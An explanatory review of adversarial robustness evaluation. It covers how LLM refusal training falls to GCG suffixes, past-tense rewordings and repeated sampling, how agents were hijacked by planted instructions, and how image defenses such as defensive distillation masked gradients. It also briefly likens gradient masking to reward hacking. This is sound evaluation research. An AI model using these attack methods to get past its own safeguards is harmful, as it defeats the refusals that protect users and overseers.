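# Why safety defenses tuned to sophisticated attacks miss naive ones

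## What makes an attack naive, and how defenses are tested

Developers protect machine-learning systems against deliberate misuse with defenses such as extra training, filters on inputs and outputs, and cleaning of the training data. Researchers test a defense by attacking it, and the outcome depends heavily on which attacks they choose. Since about 2016, defenses in several branches of the field have repeatedly withstood the elaborate attacks their designers had in mind but failed against much simpler ones, such as a rotated picture or a reworded request.

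In *HarmBench* (2024), Mazeika, Phan and colleagues trained a small language model, R2D2, to keep refusing harmful requests when an attacker appends a computed string of characters meant to break the refusal. The strings worked on 5.9% of test cases, counting one answer each, against roughly 30% for the two next-best models. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave R2D2 harmful requests reworded in the past tense, without the strings. With 20 rewordings per request, R2D2 gave harmful help on 98 of 100 requests as judged by GPT-4, up from 23 with the original wording. A second judge model counted 56, up from 21. The two experiments used different request lists and judges, so the exact gap between their results means little, but the past-tense attack succeeded more often than the strings under either judge.

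### The terms of a test

The computed strings came from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG attaches about 20 filler tokens (word fragments) to a harmful request and uses the model's derivatives to shortlist replacements that should make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. It tries several hundred of them, keeps the best, and repeats this for about 500 steps. Mazeika and colleagues put the time at 20 minutes per string for a 7-billion-parameter model on a data-center graphics chip.

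Any such experiment assumes a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, treated it as the rules of a game, which also include who moves first. A defender who moves second can train on samples of an attack, while one who moves first has to withstand attacks that nobody has shown yet. In their scheme, the attacker's permitted actions range from making changes no human could notice to submitting any input at all. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

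*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which GCG requires. The other two levels are black-box, meaning the attacker can only send inputs and observe the results. At one, the attacker sees the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs. At the other, the attacker sees only the finished text, as an ordinary chatbot user does.

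The usual measure of an attack's result is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted targets, such as individual harmful requests, on which the attack achieves its goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that the name can be misread as the share of tries that succeed. If the attacker has 50 tries at each request and one of them works, the request counts as a success, so an ASR is hard to interpret without the number of tries. It also depends on the judge, the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 examples. A rule that looks for refusal phrases agreed with the experts on 56.0% of the examples, and the best language model tested agreed on 90.7%.

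In a static evaluation, the tester runs a fixed list of attacks collected beforehand. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned for a particular defense. Standard GCG falls between the two. It computes a new string for each model, but Nasr and colleagues do not count it as adaptive when the tester runs the published algorithm without adjusting it to the defense.

Three lists of harmful requests come up again and again in this research:

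- AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published along with GCG, has 500 harmful instructions. Some nearly duplicate one another, so later researchers often use a subset of 50, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues still did in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026).
- HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviors, 110 of which involve an image. Mazeika and colleagues released it with a comparison of 18 attack methods on 33 models.
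- JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviors, each with a harmless request on the same topic. The harmless ones let a tester measure over-refusal, the usual cost of a stricter defense. Its leaderboard also records what access each attack needed and how many queries it made.

All three specify what the attacker asks for, but not how. A developer who runs a list as written, with or without GCG strings appended, has tested only one phrasing of each request.

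### Three meanings of "sophisticated"

Researchers call an attack sophisticated when it takes a lot of computation, inside knowledge of the system, or a skilled person. These need not go together, and people who certify smartcards score them separately. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, rates elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access and equipment. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, lists the smartcard scales alongside those of the CEM, a more general method for security evaluations. On the CEM scales, expertise runs from 0 for a layman to 8 for multiple experts, and knowledge of the target runs from 0 for public information to 11 for critical information.

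Nobody has agreed on point scales of this kind for attacks on language models, but a rough sorting is possible:

| Attack | Computation | Knowledge of the target | Skill needed to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on the target itself | High | High (white-box) | Low, with published code |
| GCG strings computed on another model | High | Low | Low, with published code |
| Thousands of random variations of a request | High | Low | Low |
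| An attack written by an expert by hand | Low | Low or moderate | High |
| One rewording or translation | Low | Low | Low |

The skill column would look different if it measured the skill needed to invent an attack, since devising GCG took specialists. GCG strings can also work on models other than the ones they were computed on. When any one of several strings could count as a success, those that Zou and colleagues computed on open models worked on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 2.1% of requests to Claude 2. Random variation is called best-of-N, where N is the number of tries the attacker makes. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) lists among the method's strengths that it needs no information about the model's internals. At the other extreme, according to Nasr and colleagues, expert humans routinely outperform automated attacks on language models with little more than trial and error.

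A naive attack is low in all three columns. The boundary is blurry, since 20 random variations are cheap and 10,000 are not.

Zou and colleagues' paper contains something close to a naive attack. One author took the requests on which GCG had failed against GPT-3.5 and spent at most 30 seconds on each, changing only the readable part of the prompt. Nearly all of them then worked. The computed suffix was apparently still there, so the exercise does not prove that rewording alone would have been enough.

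### Two ways to fail after passing

A defense that has passed its tests can still fail against a stronger version of the attack it was tested on, such as one with more steps or with a search tuned to get around a filter. It can also fail against a low-effort attack from a family the testers left out. An attack family is a group of attacks that change the input in the same way, such as all translations. The second kind of failure is the subject here.

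People often confuse testing with too weak an attack and leaving out a whole family of attacks, because in both cases a defense with a reported ASR near zero is later broken. The remedies differ. If the attack was too weak, the tester should put more work into it. Nasr and colleagues broke most of 12 published defenses this way, by tuning and scaling known methods. If a family was missing, more work on the families already tested may never reveal it. For example, GCG with a thousand times the compute still edits only the suffix and leaves the request before it unchanged.

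Tests with adaptive attacks can miss naive ones because an algorithm needs a defined space to search, and testers with a strong search method tend to stay inside that space. In principle, a defense that survives every adaptive attacker also survives the naive ones, because a fully adaptive attacker may do anything, including simple attacks. The borders between attack families are also partly a matter of choice. For example, a past-tense request in another language could count as a new family or as a mixture of two. This is a reason to state the borders before testing.

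R2D2 showed early signs of the problem in Mazeika and colleagues' own results. It did better on every attack they ran than the comparable model without the special training, so the training generalized to some extent. But the gains were smaller against methods unlike GCG, including some in which a second language model keeps revising the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues inferred that developers may need to train against several different attacks at once.

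### Worst case and average

Suppose a tester tries n attack families on N targets. Let s(i, x) be 1 if any permitted attack from family i succeeds on target x, and 0 if none does. Then:

ASR of family i = (1/N) × the sum of s(i, x) over all targets x

Average ASR = (1/n) × the sum of the n family ASRs

Worst-case ASR = (1/N) × the sum over all targets x of [the largest s(i, x) among the n families]

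The worst-case figure is the share of targets on which at least one family works. It describes an attacker who picks whatever succeeds on each target. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, defined both measures for image classifiers and judged the worst case the more natural one for security. The average describes an attacker who draws a family at random, which real attackers have no reason to do.

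If a defense has an ASR of 2% on nine attack families and 90% on a tenth, its average ASR is 10.8%, which looks fairly good, but its worst-case ASR is at least 90%. With more families the average looks even better, because a single family can move it by at most 1/n, where n is the number of families. R2D2 had the third-lowest average ASR of all the models in HarmBench's comparison.

If the test leaves out the bad family, the average falls to 2%, and the worst case over the remaining nine families cannot exceed 18%, the sum of their ASRs. Reporting the worst case therefore exposes a bad family only if the tester included it. Even with a complete list of families, the measured worst case is only a lower bound on the true one, because attackers can combine families. Tramèr and Boneh proved for a simple statistical model that mixing pixel noise with a small rotation or shift can do more damage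 than letting the attacker choose one or the other.

Some testers report average and worst-case scores separately. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) does so for 16 image defenses and concludes that worst-case robustness to several attacks remains a significant open problem.

### Repeated tries

Repetition makes weak attacks strong. If one try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent with the same p each time, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

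1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5% and k = 20, this comes to about 64%, so an attack that fails 19 times out of 20 will probably succeed at least once if the attacker can send 20 messages.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the model is deterministic and the attacker sends the same text each time, every try gets the same response, so repetition doesn't improve the attacker's chances. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by counting the distinct responses among the N tries. An attacker who learns from each refusal also violates independence, but can do better than the formula predicts.

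The formula also goes wrong when p differs between targets and the tester plugs in the average. Say half the requests never work and the other half work 10% of the time. The average p is again 5%, but 20 tries now succeed on 44% of requests. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a real case. CAISI staff hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read, and tried each of five attack tasks 25 times. The average ASR rose from 57% to 80%. A uniform p of 57% would have given practically 100%, but some tasks succeeded far more often than others. Over many requests, the curve can flatten into something like a power law in the number of tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) tries to explain this pattern, although *Escaping Alignment* disputes that it is a clean power law.

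Unequal numbers of tries have distorted comparisons between simple and elaborate attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published result in which varying a model's sampling settings had an 89% success rate, against 31% for GCG, a more elaborate attack. The sampling method had 392 answers per request to choose from, and GCG had one. They then sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers unusually random, and succeeded on 83%. The best of 17 purpose-built attacks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The comparison is rough, because the two studies judged success differently and Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests were hardly harmful, but it makes plain repetition a baseline that any elaborate attack ought to beat.

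Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at an ordinary sampling setting, with 50 AdvBench requests. Llama 2 7B complied with none of them when asked once. After 100 tries each, the ASR was 100% by a rule that looks for refusal phrases, 50% by a language-model judge, and about 42% by an informal reading by hand. Repetition gives the judge, as well as the model, more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly counts 1% of answers as successful attacks, independently each time, would by itself produce an ASR of 63% after 100 tries.

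## Image defenses that disabled gradient attacks, and the tests written in response (2016 to 2020)

Most early research on attacks against neural networks concerned image classifiers. An attacker takes a picture that the classifier labels correctly and changes the pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but the classifier now mislabels it. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Between 2015 and 2020 they published many defenses that stopped the usual method of finding adversarial examples but did not eliminate them. At least one of these defenses later failed when an attacker submitted the same unaltered picture over and over.

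### How a gradient attack works

An image classifier computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p_i = exp(z_i) / [the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j]

The attacker also needs a measure of how wrong the classifier is, usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class y. The loss is close to zero when the classifier is confident and correct, and it rises as p_y falls. Its gradient lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly.

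The most popular attack of this type in those years was projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from the original picture or from a random point close to it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value has moved further from the original than a limit ε allows, put it back at the limit.
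5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often a hundred times or more, and check whether the predicted class has changed.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color pictures in ten classes, testers usually let an attack change each color value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They report robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier still gets right under attack. This figure is an upper bound, because an attack can miss changes that would fool the classifier.

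A defense can make the search fail without making the classifier any better. Suppose the correct class leads the only other class by 5 logits, which gives the other class a probability of about 0.7%. Multiplying every logit by 100 keeps the classes in the same order, so the classifier gives the same answer to every picture, including every adversarial example. But the lead is now 500 logits, and the other class's probability is about 10^−217, which rounds to zero in single precision. The gradient of the loss has that probability as a factor, so it is also zero, and PGD has no direction to move in.

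This is gradient masking, in which the gradients become useless to the attacker but the model's errors remain. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model with the scaling problem. It classified 81.30% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 79.67% under an improved PGD attack with the cross-entropy loss. Two attacks that do not depend on the scale of the logits each reduced its accuracy to about 41%.

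### Defensive distillation

The best-known early case is defensive distillation. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed it as a general defense. The developer first trains a "teacher" network, dividing its logits by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. The teacher then labels the training pictures with probabilities, such as an 80% chance that a digit is a 7. The developer trains a second network on these labels, again dividing the logits by T, but drops the division when that network goes into use.

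Defensive distillation cut the success rate of attacks on one of the networks Papernot and colleagues studied from 95% to less than 0.5%. They attributed this to the gradients shrinking by a factor of 10^30. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defense also held against the fast gradient sign attack, which takes a single gradient step.

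That same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed where the protection came from. The second network learns logits about T times larger than normal to compensate for the division during training. With T = 100, the summed size of its logits averaged 482, against 5.8 for an ordinary network. Dropping the division after training therefore has much the same effect as multiplying all the logits by 100.

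The attack that distillation had stopped changes a picture of a handwritten digit a few pixels at a time, switching them fully on or off, until the network classifies it as the digit the attacker chose. It selects pixels by their effect on the logits and treats all logit changes as equally important, although some matter far more than others. Raising one class's logit from −100 to −90 leaves its probability at practically zero, while lowering the leading class's logit from 10 to 0 can change the answer. The attack worked on ordinary networks despite this flaw, but it succeeded only 0.45% of the time on a distilled network, where the logits are huge. Measuring the effect on the probabilities instead would not have been enough, because the gradients of the probabilities vanish in a distilled network.

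Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T before the softmax, took the gradient of the resulting probabilities, and slightly changed the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of pictures against a distilled network, changing 36 pixels on average, and on 86% against an ordinary network, changing 45 on average. The comparison is not quite fair because they had adjusted the attack to distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation made the network any safer.

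An attacker could also fool a distilled network without using its gradients. In a longer paper of the same year, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner computed adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, and found that these fooled distilled networks too. Researchers call this a transfer attack. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original method, and proposes a variant.

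### Ten detectors

Other researchers tried to detect adversarial examples and reject them, because classifying them correctly had proved hard. Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors from seven papers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Some were second networks trained to spot altered images, and others looked for unusual statistics in the pixels or in the classifier's inner layers.

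The first test was a generic attack, in which the attacker does not know that a detector exists. It differed from older attacks mainly in continuing past the first wrong answer until the classifier was confident of that answer. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective against it than their designers had believed, although it did not break them completely.

Carlini and Wagner next wrote a new loss for each of the ten detectors, so that a single search looked for pictures that fooled both the classifier and the detector. This broke all ten. Attackers who knew how a detector had been trained but could not see its parameters also broke all ten, by training a copy and using pictures that fooled the copy against the original. A detector counted as broken if it did no better than chance even when allowed to reject half of all unaltered pictures. For five of the detectors, the attacker did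 not need to change the pictures any more than on an unprotected network.

The designers had mostly tested their defenses with attacks that were too weak. Carlini and Wagner advised against using two of these attacks, the fast gradient sign attack and the pixel-by-pixel attack from the distillation work, in future evaluations because the images they produce are easy to detect.

### Three ways to spoil a gradient

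By 2018 developers had largely switched to testing with stronger attacks that repeat the gradient step many times, and new defenses appeared to withstand those too. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to resist attackers with full access to the model, but none offered a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking caused by the defense's design. They described three mechanisms that produce it and a way around each.

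| Mechanism | Cause | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step in the defense has no usable derivative, or causes numerical errors | Run the step normally, but use a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient |
| Stochastic gradients | The defense alters the picture or the network at random each time | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A long loop of computation shrinks the gradient to nothing or blows it up | Rewrite the problem in terms of a variable for which the loop does no harm |

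Thermometer encoding is an example of the first mechanism. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually changes none of the digits, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The attacker still uses the real encoding to get the classifier's output, but substitutes a smooth function when working out how to change the pixels.

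Athalye and colleagues used these methods to break six of the seven defenses completely, leaving them with 0% to 9% accuracy. They only partly broke the seventh, which kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits because imperfections in the defense made the theoretically best attack fail in practice.

The two remaining defenses used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what its developers had claimed. One kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks that changed pixels by up to about the usual limit, a modest score but one that reflected actual resistance to small pixel changes.

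### Why cheap checks expose a masked gradient

An attacker who can see inside a model (white-box) can also do everything an outsider (black-box) can, so the best white-box attack on a classifier is at least as strong as the best black-box attack. If the black-box attack succeeds more often in a test, the white-box attack must be malfunctioning, and its low success rate is little evidence that the defense works.

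Athalye and colleagues turned this reasoning into four warning signs:

- A single gradient step does better than many.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. These include transferred examples and attacks that only query the model.
- The attack still fails on some pictures when the tester removes the limit on how much they may change.
- Random noise within the limit finds errors that the gradient attack missed.

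They knew of no gradient-masking defense without at least one of these signs. Noise and query-only attacks work as a check because they never use the model's gradient, so masking it does not affect them. A tester can run them without understanding the defense.

A simple attack that fails is much weaker evidence about a defense than one that succeeds. The success of transferred examples depends on how closely the attacker's model resembles the target. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best transferred examples typically succeed less than half the time. They can therefore refute a claim of 90% robust accuracy but usually not one of 40%.

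Researchers still use these checks. *Keep It Real* (2025) covers defenses that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One of them, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used gradients computed through the defense but failed against black-box attacks. Another defense largely held up, and attacks using its true gradients were the strongest or nearly so, as one would expect without gradient masking.

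Gradient masking can also arise by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), classifiers trained on voting data were so confident that rounding errors set their gradients to zero, which made the classifiers look robust. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) compares masking to reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the measure without doing what its designers wanted. It warns that masking can occur despite the designers' best efforts.

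### The 2019 checklist and thirteen more defenses

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, collected advice for testers. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, summarizes several of the paper's recommendations. Testers are advised to run both attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer and attacks that accept any wrong answer. They are also advised to include random noise, consider broader threat models, choose the attack settings that work best against the defense, and try the defense on data other than images.

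Tramèr and colleagues found that the share of defenses whose developers had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then defeated all thirteen recent defenses they selected from three leading conferences. Almost all the developers of these defenses had run adaptive attacks, but they had often reused an attack made for an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried.

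Some developers had tested their defenses with attacks that stopped too early. One defense trained several networks to differ in their predictions, and its developers reported 48% accuracy after 10 PGD steps. Accuracy fell to 26% with triple the step size, then to 10% with 250 steps, 7% with three attempts per image, and zero with the addition of a different kind of attack.

Another defense, which combined many small classifiers using an error-correcting code, showed a warning sign in its developers' own results. It reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy even when each pixel value could move by half its full range. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every picture into the same flat gray, so no classifier could do better than guess. The developers had presented the graph of these results as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues traced the effect to an unstable chain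 of logarithms and exponentials. They removed it and, after a few further adjustments, reduced accuracy at the usual limit on pixel changes from a reported 57% to under 5%.

The clearest case of a naive attack involved a classifier that draws random numbers each time it processes a picture. It combines three networks and four scores, and its developers had shown that standard gradient attacks did poorly against it. Tramèr and colleagues tried random noise with many restarts, which reduced its accuracy on handwritten digits to below 50% after a few thousand trials. They then noticed that the noise was unnecessary, because the classifier misread unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time by chance. An attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the classifier made a mistake. Drawing more random numbers per picture fixes this but makes the classifier slower.

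Few of the other twelve cases were like that. Better gradient attacks broke most of the defenses. The finished attacks were simple, but finding them took expertise. The people who built them had read the code and worked out which part of each defense mattered.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein noticed that even developers who tried to follow the 2019 advice could end up with misleading results. They blamed the lack of a test that works without manual tuning for each new defense. Their answer was AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings:

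- APGD-CE, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-DLR, the same search with a new loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack, which alters random squares of pixels, queries the model and keeps the alterations that help. It uses no gradients.

The new loss is called the difference of logits ratio:

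DLR = −(z_y − the largest other logit) / (the largest logit − the third-largest logit)

Multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies the loss's numerator and denominator by 100, so the loss stays the same. The larger logits that protected distilled networks would therefore not change this loss.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts a picture as broken if any of them succeeds. On 49 models without random components, it found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported in all but one case, where the gap was 0.03 percentage points. Its figure was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for 8. The variety of attacks mattered. For example, one model had 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0% under APGD-DLR.

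*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, with more than 120 evaluations. It excluded three kinds of defense that tend to defeat standard attacks without being robust: models whose gradients are zero, models that make random choices, and models that run an optimization loop on each input. AutoAttack also gained a warning that appears when Square Attack brings accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level reached by the gradient attacks.

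K-winners-take-all, one of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to a picture make the result jump. Its designers meant this to invalidate the gradient, and they reported 52.4% accuracy under attack for the model that Croce and colleagues examined. The gradient attacks in AutoAttack reduced that to 32.34%, and adding Square Attack reduced it to 18.50%. With 30 restarts of Square Attack instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

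### Whether strong testing can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses they studied. Croce and Hein thought manual tuning was a large part of the problem, because developers tune differently and some do it badly.

The two groups tested some of the same defenses, and the shared results support both groups' work. AutoAttack reduced the defense made of differing networks to 0% accuracy without adjustment, although at a somewhat larger limit on pixel changes. It did the same to the model that had kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE, which came from another paper on Tramèr and colleagues' list. AutoAttack did not fully break k-winners-take-all, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced even an adversarially trained version to 0.16% accuracy by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points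 around each picture.

Croce and Hein claimed only that AutoAttack should be the minimum test for a new defense. RobustBench follows the same idea by listing the AutoAttack result and the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved in separate columns. An automatic suite can reliably show that a defense is bad, but a person still needs to examine defenses that score well.

Later researchers tried to automate more of that work. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that assembles the attack suite from AutoAttack's components. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave AI agents the paper and code for each of 75 image defenses and asked them to produce adversarial examples. One agent succeeded on 75% of the 24 defenses rewritten as course exercises but on only 13% of the 51 in original research code. The best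 agent on the research code succeeded on 21%. These agents used models that are now old, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A year later, agents in *Claudini* (2026) invented white-box algorithms for attacking language models, and these outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes that defenses be tested against at least this kind of automated research. That goes well beyond a fixed suite of attacks, and it weakens the 2020 claim that adapting an attack to a defense requires a person. But an agent asked to improve a white-box algorithm still has little reason to try simply rewording a request.

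The history of image attacks may also have encouraged too much faith in algorithmic attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that gradient attacks, which take little compute, broke image defenses far more reliably than any human could, but that the same approach has worked less well on language models.

### Whether defenses have overfitted to the standard suite

Any fixed public test encourages developers to tune their defenses to it. Croce and colleagues worried about this from the start, so they asked outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. The pressure to tune defenses to the test has since grown. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls testing with AutoAttack an "unwritten rule", and *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as still the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind.

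There is little direct evidence of overfitting. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest case. The defense makes several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. On CIFAR-10 it kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, but ordinary PGD with 500 steps reduced accuracy to 54.0%. Zhang and colleagues then attacked a copy of the model with a simpler rule for combining predictions and used the resulting images against the original model, which reduced accuracy to 32.6%. When they averaged gradients over the model's randomness and combined their best attacks, accuracy fell to about 11%.

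AutoAttack failed here, but this was not clearly a case of overfitting. The defense makes random choices, and RobustBench excludes such defenses because standard attacks are unreliable against them. A simple check of the attack would also have exposed the problem. Testers can retrain the model's last layer so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then see whether the attack finds it. The original evaluation passed this check only 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also had to correct their own attack after one of the defense's designers discovered that an early version changed pictures by up to ten times the permitted amount.

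There is also evidence that defenses tuned against AutoAttack did not overfit to its gradient methods. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks against leading RobustBench defenses on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One of the strongest transfer attacks succeeded 87.39% of the time against an ordinary model but 2.17% of the time against one with adversarial training from 2020. Its success rate should have stayed high if the defenses had only learned to block AutoAttack's gradient methods. Djilani and colleagues concluded that defenses tuned against AutoAttack generalize well to black-box attacks. However, they also found that computing the attack examples on a robust model instead of an ordinary one raised success by 6.49 points on average.

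The best image defenses since 2020 probably resist small pixel changes better than ordinary models, and not only in AutoAttack's tests. But *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes even this "toy" version of the problem as largely unsolved after a decade of work, and considers many evaluations still not rigorous enough. *VanillaBench* finds that robust models are still substantially less accurate on unaltered pictures. *Auto-ART* (2026) notes that no single procedure yet checks for gradient masking across deterministic models, randomized models, models that handle several types of input, and agents.

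These tests would miss a broader kind of overfitting, because all four attacks in AutoAttack, like the black-box attacks that Djilani and colleagues ran, search only images that differ from the original by a small amount per pixel. Croce and colleagues call robustness to such changes necessary but not sufficient. RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for common image corruptions, which are much more naive, but it reports average accuracy across them and assumes no attacker who picks the worst one. MultiRobustBench let the attacker choose among nine kinds of attack, and according to *Auto-ART*, the worst-case accuracy of the models evaluated was below random guessing.

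## Rotated and shifted images, and what a real attacker would do (2017 to the present)

Nearly all the attacks on image classifiers described so far follow one rule, which lets the attacker change each picture only slightly, pixel by pixel. If x is the original picture and x' the altered one, both written as lists of pixel values, then x' has to satisfy

‖x' − x‖_p ≤ ε

Researchers call the set of permitted pictures an ℓp ball around x, where p determines how they measure distance from x. With p = ∞, the distance is the largest change to any single value, as in the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8. With p = 2, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With p = 0, it is the number of values that changed.

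Pictures very close to the original by this measure look the same to a person, but so do some that are far from it. Moving a photograph one pixel to the right is almost invisible, but it can change a pixel on a sharp edge from black to white, a change of 255 where the limit is 8. A slight rotation has the same effect along most edges. So anyone with a basic photo editor can make a harmless-looking picture that is far outside the limit within which developers trained and tested their defenses.

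### Three ways to look for a bad rotation

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how much damage rotations and shifts do on their own. Their attacker picks three numbers: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. Counting from the center of the picture, the pixel at (u, v) moves to

u' = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v' = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

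They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's size. That is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 24 pixels for ImageNet. They compared three ways of choosing the numbers:

- The gradient attack starts from a random choice and takes 200 steps in the direction that raises the classifier's loss.
- Grid search tries 31 angles with 5 horizontal and 5 vertical shifts, 775 combinations in all.
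- Worst-of-k draws k random combinations and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. They used k = 10.

Only the gradient attack needs access to the model's internals. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each model still classified correctly. "Pixel-trained" models were adversarially trained against small pixel changes.

| Model | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of 10 | Gradient | Grid |
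|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31 | 94.23 | 73.32 | 79.84 | 26.02 |
| MNIST, pixel-trained | 98.65 | 88.02 | 51.18 | 81.23 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62 | 60.93 | 20.13 | 62.69 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel-trained | 80.21 | 58.33 | 19.38 | 33.24 | 6.02 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.96 | 63.39 | 47.83 | 63.12 | 31.42 |

On MNIST, the pixel-trained model did far worse than the ordinary one under grid search, with 1.20% accuracy compared with 26.02%. The difference came from the shifts. The two models were about equal when the attacker could only rotate the digits, at 72.03% and 70.98%, but when the attacker could only shift them, the pixel-trained model fell to 34.13% while the ordinary one stayed at 89.80%. On CIFAR-10 the pixel-trained model did slightly better, so this kind of training does not always make rotations and shifts more harmful, but it gave very little protection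 against them.

The gradient attack was surprisingly poor. Trying ten random rotations and shifts cut the ordinary CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 20.13%, while 200 gradient steps cut it only to 62.69%. Even a single random rotation and shift lowered accuracy slightly more than the gradient attack did.

Engstrom and colleagues explained this by plotting the loss against the angle and the shift for a few pictures. The plots showed many separate peaks, most of them low, and on MNIST large flat areas as well. A search that always goes uphill stops at a nearby peak, which is often too low to change the classifier's answer, and flat areas give it no direction to move in. The angles that fool a classifier also fall in scattered ranges. Earlier work on small pixel changes had found peaks of similar height, so it mattered little which one a search reached. The ordinary models here had no defense that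 could have masked their gradients, although random tries beating a gradient attack is normally a warning sign of such masking.

Pictures also differ greatly in how easy they are to attack. On CIFAR-10, 20.13% of pictures were still classified correctly under all ten random changes, whereas only 0.7% would have been if every picture had the same independent 60.93% chance each time. For most pictures, only a few combinations of rotation and shift in the grid caused errors, but for a sizable minority at least a fifth did.

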